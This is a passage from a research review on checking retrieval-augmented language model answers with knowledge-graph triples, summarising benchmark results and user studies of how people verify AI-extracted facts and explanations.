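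González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a set of short scientific claims paired with research abstracts. They counted a claim as supported if the abstract supported all its triples, and as refuted if the software found a contradiction for any of them. TripleCheck's F1 was 0.70, and two of the four other systems tested on the same claims scored higher, at 0.74 and 0.79. Those two were entailment models, fairly small language models used to check whether one text follows from another. Neither they nor TripleCheck had been trained on SciFact. Unlike a single verdict, TripleCheck's output shows which part of a claim has a problem, but this test gives no evidence that triples made the verdicts more accurate. The test also used single claims, while RAG answers are often much longer.

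About 10% of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted got the label "supported by graph only". One was the claim about vitamin B12, which is well established but wasn't in the abstract supplied with it. In such a case, the system should find a better source, and the user has no reason to reject the claim.

The only user feedback came from one biomedical researcher, who reviewed 30 claims, then completed a questionnaire and an interview. The researcher liked being able to accept some parts of a claim and question others, but warned that too much detail could overwhelm people who aren't specialists. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher assumed the search had missed a document rather than doubting the claim. That may be too trusting, because software extracted the graph's triples too. González and colleagues didn't measure whether the labels improved the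 researcher's judgments, but they plan a study comparing users with and without the labels.

### Comparing an answer only with extracted triples

TripleCheck can go back to the text when it finds no matching triple. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) tested GraphEval+, a method that compares triples only with other triples. It builds on GraphEval, an earlier system that extracts triples from a model's output and compares each one with the source text. GraphEval+ also extracts triples from the source, finds the ones closest in meaning to each output triple, and uses an entailment model to compare them.

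The test used 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. People had rated the summaries for consistency with the articles. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a method correctly identifies and the share of inconsistent summaries that it correctly identifies. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Unit of comparison | Balanced accuracy |
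|---|---|---|
| HHEM | whole summary | 66% |
| GraphEval | triples from the summary, against the article | 71.5% |
| GraphEval+ | triples from the summary, against triples from the article | 53% |
| SICI-0 | single sentences | 67% |
| SICI-1 | sentences with their neighbors | 70% |

GraphEval+ scored 53%, barely better than chance. Agrawal suggests this is partly because the software counted every failed extraction as a false claim. A developer could fix that, so 53% probably understates how well the general approach can work. GraphEval+ was also slower, taking eight hours compared with about half an hour for the sentence methods.

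Comparing isolated triples can also miss support for a claim, because a single triple may not justify it even when the full source does. Better programming wouldn't fix this. In an example from the paper, a model's output includes the claim that a Mr. Blackwell symbolizes the preservation of traditional practices. In the closest source triple, Blackwell argues that the practices are intrinsic to the town's identity. The entailment score was only 0.243 out of 1, though the full source might well justify the claim.

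Even a perfect comparison between an answer and the extracted triples would miss many errors. Suppose a system answers 100 questions from extracted triples and gets 20 wrong. The comparison would miss 12 of these errors because the extractor produced a false triple or dropped a condition, and the model repeated the triple accurately. It would catch the other 8, where the triples were right but the model misused them, for instance by attributing one drug's effect to another.

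| Answers | Number | Match the triples? | Match the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | yes | yes |
| Wrong because of bad triples | 12 | yes | no |
| Wrong because the model misused good triples | 8 | no | no |

A checker that compares answers only with the extracted triples can catch at most 8 of the 20 errors. If it caught all 8, it would approve 92 answers, and 12 of those (13%) would be wrong. A better checker wouldn't help, because those 12 answers agree with the triples.

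To catch the other 12, the software has to compare the answers or the triples with the source text. Even then, it would catch only five or six of them if it detected errors at the same rate as the language model that judged facts for Jacobson and colleagues. A separately built graph might also expose some of the 12, as long as it doesn't contain the same mistakes.

### Triples, sentences and whole answers

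Checking each part of an answer separately can catch an error that evidence for the other parts might hide. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim with three parts, where the evidence strongly supports two and contradicts the third. A model that judges the whole claim at once may overlook the contradiction. If the model judges each part separately, the software can reject the whole claim whenever one part fails.

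Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of splitting responses in *RefChecker*. They collected 2,100 responses from seven language models, and people labeled 11,000 triples from these responses as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Seven checking programs then judged the responses whole, by sentence, by short phrase and by triple. On average, checking by sentence scored 5 F1 points higher than checking whole responses, and checking by triple scored 10 points higher than checking whole responses. Short phrases did worse than sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped.

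Triples may have had an advantage in this comparison, because annotators made the answer key by labeling triples. If extraction dropped an error from a response, the answer key would miss that error too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the format can leave out important meaning, such as the date in (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 but false in 2022.

Extracting triples from an answer is much easier than extracting them from a long web page. When people checked 30 samples, GPT-4's triples had 98.2% precision and 92.2% recall. At that recall, about one claim in 13 would go unchecked because GPT-4 didn't extract it as a triple.

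The checking programs made more mistakes than the extractors. The best checker labeled 81% of the triples correctly. Claude 2 often marked a claim as contradicted when the reference text didn't cover it, because it relied on information from its training. Users can't depend on a checker like that to find out what their documents contain.

Each extra triple also gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it approves 95% of correct triples, its mistakes are independent, and one failed triple is enough to reject an answer. The chance that a completely correct answer with *n* triples passes is

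0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 86% for 3 triples, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20.

This helps explain why studies of splitting disagree. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting mainly helped weaker checkers. For stronger ones, mistakes in the splitting could outweigh the gain, and results eventually got worse as the number of pieces grew. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

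Later work has mostly tried to find out when splitting helps. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) adjusted the size of the pieces to suit each checker, which raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average over fixed ways of splitting.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied how the evidence supplied with each piece of a claim affects fact-checking. The researchers split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences that settled each one. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumors that were known to be true or false. Its F1 was 56.4% when it received each rumor whole with all its evidence. Splitting the rumors raised F1 to 62.7% when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but only to 58.7% when the rumor's full evidence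 was repeated for each smaller claim.

These gains depended on giving the model the annotators' verdict on every smaller claim. Without those verdicts, F1 with matched evidence fell to 54.9%, slightly below the result for whole rumors. On a larger set of claims from other fields, splitting claims without providing verdicts or matched evidence lowered F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%. A triple linked to its exact source passage would supply the matched evidence, but the checker would still have to judge the triple correctly.

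Splitting can also change what a claim means. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting software turns it into a statement with his correct birth date, the check passes and the original error goes unnoticed. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made checks of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some of the smaller questions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model trained to split claims sometimes left several parts together, and the checker then approved them on partial evidence.

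A small claim often needs context from the rest of the answer, but adding that context makes the claim larger again. *DnDScore*, by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, gives the checker both the small claim and a version with its context restored, so the checker can judge only the small claim and use the context to identify what it refers to. A triple could similarly come with its original sentence.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

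When the evidence is already a graph, software can compare a claim with triples directly. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compares several methods on FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims about facts in DBpedia. Each claim comes with all the triples that involve the entities it names, more than 50 on average. The software must decide whether the triples support or refute the claim.

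| Method | All claims | Claims with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 hand-designed features | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Graph neural network | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT, reading the triples as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

BERT, a small language model from 2018, did far better than the methods designed around the graph's structure, such as graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's links. This is probably because BERT could compare the words of the claim with the words of each triple. Software may therefore check triples best by treating them as short sentences.

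The hand-designed features that the paper calls "symbolic" are mostly statistics, such as the number of links and how many of the claim's entities appear in the graph. The 66.5% therefore doesn't show how well an exact search for a triple would work. BERT also benefited from training on 86,367 claims from the same dataset.

Upadhyay and colleagues also gave 300 of the claims to two general-purpose models without that training. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 71.7% without the triples to 84.3% with them, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 74.7% to 84.0%. These are older models that don't reason at length before answering, so current ones may do better.

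With the triples, GPT-4.1 mini correctly judged 93.8% of the false claims but only 69.9% of the true ones. These rates imply that it rejected 37 of 123 true claims and accepted 11 of 177 false ones, so a user who saw its verdicts would get many false alarms. The triples also did not help it with claims that require several linked facts. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the necessary triples may have been more than one step away from the entities in the claim and therefore not supplied.

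FactKG has no "not found" label, but a real checker needs one because a graph extracted from documents always lacks some of the facts in them. A missing triple is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

The models cited about six triples per claim on average. The paper presents this as confirmation that they engaged with the evidence, but its limitations section notes that nobody checked whether the cited triples justified the verdicts.

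### Quotations as an alternative

A system can also show the exact words of its source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and to give a verbatim quotation for every claim. Software searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

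The string search needs no judgment about meaning, and it caught many bad quotations from small models. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, compared with all of Claude Opus 5's. But a genuine quotation may not prove the claim beside it:

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
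| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of Opus 5's other quotations supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommended aspirin for that purpose but didn't mention when to start. A few claims applied a recommendation to a wider group of patients than the quotation did, the same kind of mistake as in the drug example.

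When a language model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had therefore mostly chosen quotations that were too short or incomplete. Two of the researchers also labeled 70 cases without seeing the judging model's verdicts. They agreed with the model about as often as with each other, so the low scores probably aren't due to errors by the judging model.

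Triples allow some of the same checks and make others harder:

| Step | Quotation | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the evidence is in the source | exact search of the text | needs a stored passage or a judgment about meaning |
| Judge whether it supports the claim | the judge reads the source's own words | the judge reads the extractor's version |
| Find other statements about the same fact | difficult if the wording differs | a search of the graph, if names and relations are consistent |
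| Find conflicting values | needs a judgment about meaning | a search, followed by a check of the sources |

Software can search a graph for an exact triple, but a match shows only that the extractor produced that triple. Searching the source for the triple's exact words often fails even when the triple is right, as it did with the Volvo report.

If each triple's provenance record includes a quotation, the software can use the graph to find relevant facts. It should then judge support by comparing each fact's quotation directly with the user's question and the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, because a quotation can support a triple without supporting the answer.

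## What people do when shown facts as a graph

A person still has to decide whether to accept an answer, even when software has marked its claims as supported or unsupported. In the surveys and interviews for *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants*, 11 of the 20 professionals wanted a language model to justify its answers with visuals from the knowledge graph. One wanted tools to "point back to the underlying knowledge graph". Another suggested that the model mark which information came from the graph and which from its own knowledge. A third asked for links between the words of an answer and the matching parts of the graph, to avoid mistaking an invention for a fact.

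They most often said they wanted visuals to increase their trust in the model. But if a display makes people trust right and wrong answers equally, it doesn't help them check those answers. Members of the same research group later built a system with such displays and watched people use it.

### LinkQ and its five displays

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to turn a user's question into a query over a knowledge graph. Software runs the query, and the model summarizes the results. The study used two existing graphs, Wikidata for general knowledge and BRON for cyberattack methods and software weaknesses. LinkQ doesn't extract any triples, so its errors come mostly from the query. If the model picks the wrong entity or relation, the answer can be wrong even when every triple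 in the graph is right.

LinkQ has five displays to help users notice this:

- a state diagram of the steps the system goes through, with the current one highlighted
- an editor with the query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF graphs, and the model's explanation of it
- a table of the entities and relations in the query, with a short description of each
- a query graph, which draws the query as a network with blanks for the facts it will look up
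- a results graph, which fills in those blanks

The query graph for the birthplace of the 2019 men's Wimbledon champion would connect the tournament to a blank for the winner, and the winner to a blank for the birthplace. Users can also read the results in a table. Caution icons mark text the model wrote.

The researchers first tested LinkQ without users, on 120 questions about Wikidata. For comparison, they had GPT-4 write queries on its own.

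| Question type | Example | LinkQ | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | which of two basketball players won more MVP awards | 91.7% | 20.8% |
| Yes/no | whether John Adams was the second US president | 87.5% | 54.2% |
| Generic | the year Marie Curie won the chemistry Nobel | 79.2% | 33.3% |
| Multi-hop | the birthplace of the 2002 literature laureate | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| Intersection | which member of a band is Mark Wahlberg's brother | 54.2% | 12.5% |

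With 24 questions of each type, this comes to 93 right answers for LinkQ and 33 for GPT-4. Li, Appleby and colleagues ran each question three times and counted it as correct if any of the three answers was right (*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs*, 2025), so someone who asks only once would get a wrong answer more often than the table shows. GPT-4's scores are for writing queries, so they don't show how often it would have answered correctly from memory.

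### How 14 practitioners checked the answers

Li and colleagues recruited 14 people who worked in AI and data science, mainly on cybersecurity. Eight rated themselves as experienced with knowledge graphs, four had little experience, and two were in between. Three had helped with the early design of LinkQ. The participants answered questions with LinkQ and explained their thinking aloud in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

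The researchers warned all participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, and demonstrated this with a Harry Potter question that gave unexpected results. For the Wikidata tasks, they deliberately included some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

Seven participants checked answers by following links to sources. For the Wimbledon question, they opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed in his Wimbledon statistics that he had won in 2019, and then looked up his birthplace.

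Five people cross-checked LinkQ's answer by asking it about related facts. LinkQ had answered that Fergie was the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, so they asked whether she belonged to the group, who was in the cast, and what the dates of the group and the film were. This can expose a bad query, but if the graph contains a wrong fact, querying it again may return the same error.

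Four participants accepted answers without checking them. One said, "I don't really know whether it's right or not, but it says it is." This was more common with BRON, because participants felt they didn't know that graph well enough to judge. Some participants behaved in more than one of the ways described in this section, so the counts add up to more than 14.

Everyone preferred the table to the results graph, and nobody used the graph as their main view, although some thought it would look good in a presentation. One participant said the graph would be more useful if it added related facts beyond the query results.

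### Why experts trusted wrong answers

Participants who knew knowledge graphs well spent much of their time studying the query and the query graph. If the structure matched what they expected, they tended to believe the answer, even when it was wrong. Before LinkQ had run the query, one participant was certain that the answer would be correct.

Checking the query's structure is sensible, but it reveals only some errors. Suppose the model had picked the 2019 women's tournament by mistake. The query graph would still run from a tournament to its winner to a birthplace, as an expert would expect, but it would lead to Simona Halep's birthplace. The expert would have to read the tournament's label or description to notice the mistake. Even a correct query can give a wrong answer if the knowledge graph contains an outdated fact or lacks one the query needs.

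Participants with little graph experience almost never looked at a query before running it. One explained that people who don't know SPARQL can't tell whether a query is right. The query graph also confused some of them, because they couldn't interpret its variables and relations. One would have been happy with only the answer and a source to click on.

The more skeptical of these participants turned to the table of entities or to the model's explanation. The table describes the entities in plain language. The explanation is a weaker check because the same model wrote the query. If the model misinterpreted the question, its explanation may be clear even though the query is wrong.

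### Errors that people explained away

Some participants noticed an answer looked wrong, then thought of a reason it might be right. One participant using LinkQ got the answer that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023. The participant thought the film was too old for that, but remembered a recent sequel and suggested it might have won. The original won in 2001, and the sequel didn't come out until 2024.

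Another participant asked about vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. LinkQ wrongly returned no results, and the participant decided this made sense because Chrome "probably has a lot of support". An empty result is especially easy to explain away because there is no triple on the screen to question.

Li and colleagues suspect that the displays made people overconfident, and that the state diagram was probably the main cause. Participants liked the diagram best because it let them follow what the system was doing. But it can show that the system has finished searching for an entity without showing whether it found the right one.

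The study had no group that used LinkQ without the displays, so it can't confirm this suspicion. People who saw only the answer might have explained away the *Gladiator* error just as easily. The paper also doesn't report what share of the wrong answers people caught. It does show that experienced people can accept wrong answers even when they have been warned and can see the query and the evidence.

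Participants also got answers that lacked qualifiers. When they asked how much films had earned at the box office, LinkQ gave figures without indicating whether these were worldwide or for one region. A user could draw the wrong conclusion even when the query and the figure were both correct.

### When users know the subject

Li and colleagues also demonstrated LinkQ to two cybersecurity experts who use BRON in their daily work but don't consider themselves experts on knowledge graphs. Both doubted that a language model could navigate such a complex graph. They asked LinkQ for a list of known attacker groups, then for the techniques of one group, and then for the five most common techniques across all the groups. LinkQ answered all three questions, and the last answer surprised both experts.

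At other times LinkQ wrongly reported that there was no data. The experts could often fix this by specifying which relations to use, because they knew the graph. A participant in the larger study accepted an error of this kind, the empty result for Chrome. The experts also asked to see several versions of a query when the model was uncertain, so they could choose between them. The demonstration had two users and no count of errors, so it can't show how reliably such experts notice missing results.

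*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a system closer to the ones in earlier sections, because software had extracted its triples from text. The system's graph, FoodAtlas, draws on more than 155,000 scientific papers and connects foods to the chemicals they contain, and chemicals to diseases. Five students, two in food science and three in computer science, used a chatbot with a table of the triples it had retrieved.

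The researchers planted errors by interfering with the software. For example, they made it choose at random among the three best matches for a name, and mix up chemicals associated with more of a disease and those associated with less. The students knew that answers might contain errors, but not where.

Participants generally read the answer first and then searched the table for rows that agreed with it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information". Another relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe". Searching for agreement can't expose an error that appears in both the table and the answer, such as a reversed relation.

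The table's layout caused problems too. The students found it hard to see how a food relates to a disease, because they had to combine a row about the food and a chemical with another row about the chemical and the disease. Some also thought that entities were more important if they were near the top of the table or appeared often. The software had sorted the rows by type of relation, so neither position nor frequency indicated importance.

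Lee and colleagues then built VArify, a new interface that shows a summary of the evidence and a graph before the answer. Users must tick a box to confirm they have reviewed the evidence. Six people with at least three years of food science experience tried it, this time without planted errors.

One of them wondered why the system had found so little about heart disease and discovered that it had matched the term to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Choosing the broader term brought up much more evidence. The same person doubted a triple stating that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound from turmeric. The source sentence showed that researchers had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment.

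Without that link to the source, the triple would have been hard to disprove. But the user's knowledge of food science made them suspicious enough to open it. Two of the food scientists also noticed that the graph left out doses and concentrations, which they needed to judge whether a food would have any effect. A reader without this training might not have noticed the omission.

When the evidence was shown first, one participant found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed with either interface. They also point out that VArify can't alert users to a missing fact they don't already know about.

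### Better answers and better checking

A graph can improve answers without making them easier to check. Sapidis and colleagues report a user study of their system, SemanticRAG. When it used a knowledge graph, it scored at least 20% higher than either a language model alone or ordinary RAG on both answer correctness and user satisfaction. The article doesn't give the number of participants, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

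Suppose one system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. People who accept every answer will be right 70 times with one system and 90 times with the other, although they haven't caught a single error with either. To measure checking, researchers need two other figures:

- errors caught = wrong answers rejected ÷ wrong answers shown
- false alarms = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

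Both are necessary, because a person who rejects everything catches every error.

*An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering* (Ramkumar, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, did test whether people could spot wrong answers. It describes TRACE, a tool that displays 50 entities from a knowledge graph and highlights the path of triples behind an answer in green. Five undergraduates and seven postgraduate researchers each judged six answers, half of them wrong, with paths of one, two or three links. The table shows how often the thesis reports that participants were right.

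| Links in the path | Answer shown | Undergraduates | Postgraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | wrong | 80% | 85.7% |
| 2 | right | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | wrong | 60% | 71.4% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 85.7% |
| 3 | wrong | 40% | 57.1% |

According to these figures, participants caught 24 of the 36 wrong answers and did worse as the paths got longer. But the individual responses in the thesis's appendix don't match the table. The comments beside those responses suggest that "Incorrect" means the participant rejected the answer. If so, participants caught only 19 of the 36, and the undergraduates caught 4 of 15 rather than 9. If "Incorrect" means the participant was mistaken, participants caught 17 of the 36.

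On the easiest questions, undergraduates rated the highlighted path 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness when the answer was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. On questions with three links, the ratings were 3.6 and 2.8. People can find a path very useful even when it leads to a wrong answer. TRACE is meant for people without technical training, but all 12 participants were already familiar with graph interfaces, so the thesis doesn't show how well its intended users would do. It also has no comparison group that saw the evidence as text.

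### Graphs compared with text

Two controlled experiments compared graphs with text and measured how well people detected errors. In both, however, the graph showed a language model's reasoning, and participants had no source documents to check.

For *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recruited 204 adults in the United States through an online platform. Some saw the model's reasoning as text with headings and bullet points, and others saw it as an interactive graph. Each box in the graph held a short triple or label and showed the full sentence when the reader pointed at it. Lines between the boxes marked which statements supported or contradicted others. Both versions came from the same argument.

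About half the participants solved logic puzzles written in words, and the rest solved puzzles made of visual patterns. Each person answered 15 questions and could change each answer after seeing the model's reasoning. For five of the questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

On the word puzzles, people with the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than people with text, and corrected the model's wrong answer 12.7 points more often. This advantage came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points. The graph made no reliable difference on easy puzzles.

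On the visual puzzles, people corrected the model's errors less often with the graph (by 23.3 points) and rejected correct reasoning more often (by 18.6 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that boxes and lines suit an argument made of statements but don't help someone who has to compare shapes in a picture.

Participants found the graph less satisfying than text on the word puzzles, where it helped them, and more satisfying on the visual puzzles, where it hurt. Satisfaction scores like those for SemanticRAG therefore can't replace a measure of how many errors people catch.

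This is also the best evidence here on readers who aren't graph specialists, although nearly three quarters of the participants had a university degree. The graph helped with word puzzles mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Those who enjoy it less did about equally well with graph and text. Wang and colleagues also cite Delarue and colleagues' earlier study of recommendation systems, in which people found graphs easier to use than another kind of explanation but sometimes understood more from text.

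The word puzzles are easier to check than most RAG answers because each puzzle contains everything a person needs. Unlike the text, the graph also used color, let people open and close branches, and looked shorter at first, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from writing statements as triples.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the other experiment, in which 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school mathematics problems. The graph showed quantities as boxes and calculations as lines. Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the graph and 73.5% with plain text.

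These percentages are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the exact step with the error, which was 85.2% with the graph and 66.1% with plain text.

But students also did better than the plain-text group with two other interactive formats. They found the faulty step 79.3% of the time with the one based on text and 80.1% with the one that looked like computer code. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. All three had colored quantities and a summary of the problem, and two also showed one step at a time. Those features may explain much of the improvement. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

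None of these studies gave one group triples extracted from a source and another group the original passage, then counted the errors each group caught. Lee and colleagues call for a controlled comparison with planted errors as the next step for their system. A similar test of extracted triples should include some errors where a condition has been left out, such as the age group in the drug trial.

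## How other kinds of evidence affect human checking

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on passages, whole documents, citations and written explanations than on triples. The results don't apply directly to triples, but they suggest what helps people catch errors and what makes them too trusting.

### The CSIRO experiment

An experiment from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is the most relevant because participants had to check facts that an AI had extracted. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 adults in the United States and showed them tables of facts from three news articles about research on threatened animals. Each table had five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

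An entry in such a table is very close to a triple, with the study as subject, the field as relation and the answer as object. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, one entry amounts to (study, location, Scotland). Other entries hold several claims, such as the main finding that feeding carrion to predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%.

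An open language model, GPT-OSS 20B, filled in the tables. All 15 of its answers were correct, so the researchers had it write a plausible wrong version of each. For example, the wrong location for the capercaillie study was Alberta, Canada. Participants had to mark each answer correct or incorrect, and on average 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 54, which received different help:

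- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the name of its field
- a language model's explanation of the answer

Only the first group could read the whole article. The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but their prompt asked the model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

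| | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The times cover only correct judgments. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the three groups were about equally confident.

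### Similar accuracy, fewer errors caught

Someone who judged every answer correctly would have accepted 70% of them. The explanation group accepted 86.5%, and Irons and colleagues found that it was significantly worse than both other groups at spotting wrong answers. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of errors that each group caught follows from its accuracy and acceptance:

errors caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3)

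This gives approximately the following rates:

| | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (wrong answers rejected) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarms (right answers rejected) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong. The explanation group missed about 18 of these errors, while the group with the full document missed about 8. But the explanation group rejected about one correct answer, compared with about six for the document group. Those fewer wrong rejections offset about half of the extra missed errors, so the difference in overall accuracy was small.

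With a more accurate AI, the explanation group could do better than the document group. If each group's rates of rejecting right answers and wrong answers stayed the same, but only 10% of the answers were wrong, the explanation group would judge 92% of answers correctly and the document group 89%. If half the answers were wrong, the figures would be 69% and 82%. A developer who tested explanations on a fairly accurate system might therefore conclude that they help people check answers, even though people who read them miss more errors than the document group does.

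Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they had more trust in the AI that extracted the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers conclude that the AI is accurate, which could make them check less carefully.

The 40% applies to explanations from a model asked to argue for the answer. Explanations from a model asked to look for mistakes might have alerted participants to many more of them.

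### Answers that combine several facts

The type of help did not significantly affect accuracy on simple answers, such as the location of a study. For answers that contained a list or a summary, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with passages were also somewhat less accurate than those with the full document, but that difference could be due to chance.

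The explanation group accepted these harder answers especially often, perhaps because accepting was easier than checking. The passage group accepted fewer of them than the document group did. A careful reader may reject a correct summary because three paragraphs don't contain support for all of it.

This is mildly encouraging for triples, because a triple resembles a simple answer, and a short piece of evidence seemed to be enough to check simple answers. Splitting the main finding about the capercaillie into separate triples might turn one hard check into several easy ones. But nobody in the experiment tried this, and Irons and colleagues describe their comparison of simple and combined answers as exploratory.

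The wrong answers also differed from the errors that triples tend to introduce. A reader who finds the right paragraph can see at once that the study took place in Scotland, not Alberta. A missing age limit in an otherwise true fact would be harder to notice. The participants were members of the public reading popular articles, and Irons and colleagues expect that professional curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

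### Fetching evidence or recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation. Software can fetch information and leave the decision to a person, or it can recommend a decision. People usually benefit when software fetches information, but when it recommends a decision, they tend to pay less attention and miss more of its errors. The passages only provided information, whereas the explanations recommended accepting or rejecting the answer.

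Google DeepMind tested the same distinction more directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, compared with 75.1% for human raters working alone.

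The researchers then focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly, so people had a chance to improve on it. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and all of them could also search the web.

One display showed raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. It helped them when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When the fact-checker was right, raters with this display judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference.

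Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the fact-checker was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so selecting the quotations was useful. Showing some raters two opposing arguments about the same sentence also made no difference.

Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the fact-checker decided the cases it was confident about and raters with quotations decided the rest. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made them significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. An evidence display that helps a new user may therefore do little for an auditor who checks facts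 every day.

### Where a triple fits in

A selected triple could serve as evidence or as a recommendation. If software retrieves every triple about the drug and relapse, including any that report no effect, it gives the user evidence to weigh. If it shows only (drug, reduces, relapse) beside the answer "yes", it comes close to recommending a verdict, because the triple makes almost the same claim as the answer.

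The software in the CSIRO experiment also chose passages because they resembled the answer. But someone checking the wrong main finding about the capercaillie might come across the true figures elsewhere in the same paragraph. A reader given a triple sees only the extractor's version of what the source claims, without the surrounding text that might contradict it.

Triples therefore probably fall somewhere between quotations and explanations, though no experiment has tested this. Showing each triple next to its source passage, along with any conflicting triples, would make the display more like fetching evidence. A label such as TripleCheck's "fully supported" recommends a verdict, so these two experiments apply most directly to such labels.

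### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Fetched evidence can also persuade people to accept an error. Chanda, Wies and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center tested a RAG system called CORA with 46 physicians working in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was correct, and could then change their own answer.

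Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The next table covers cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | No source seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician corrected the mistake | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
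| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

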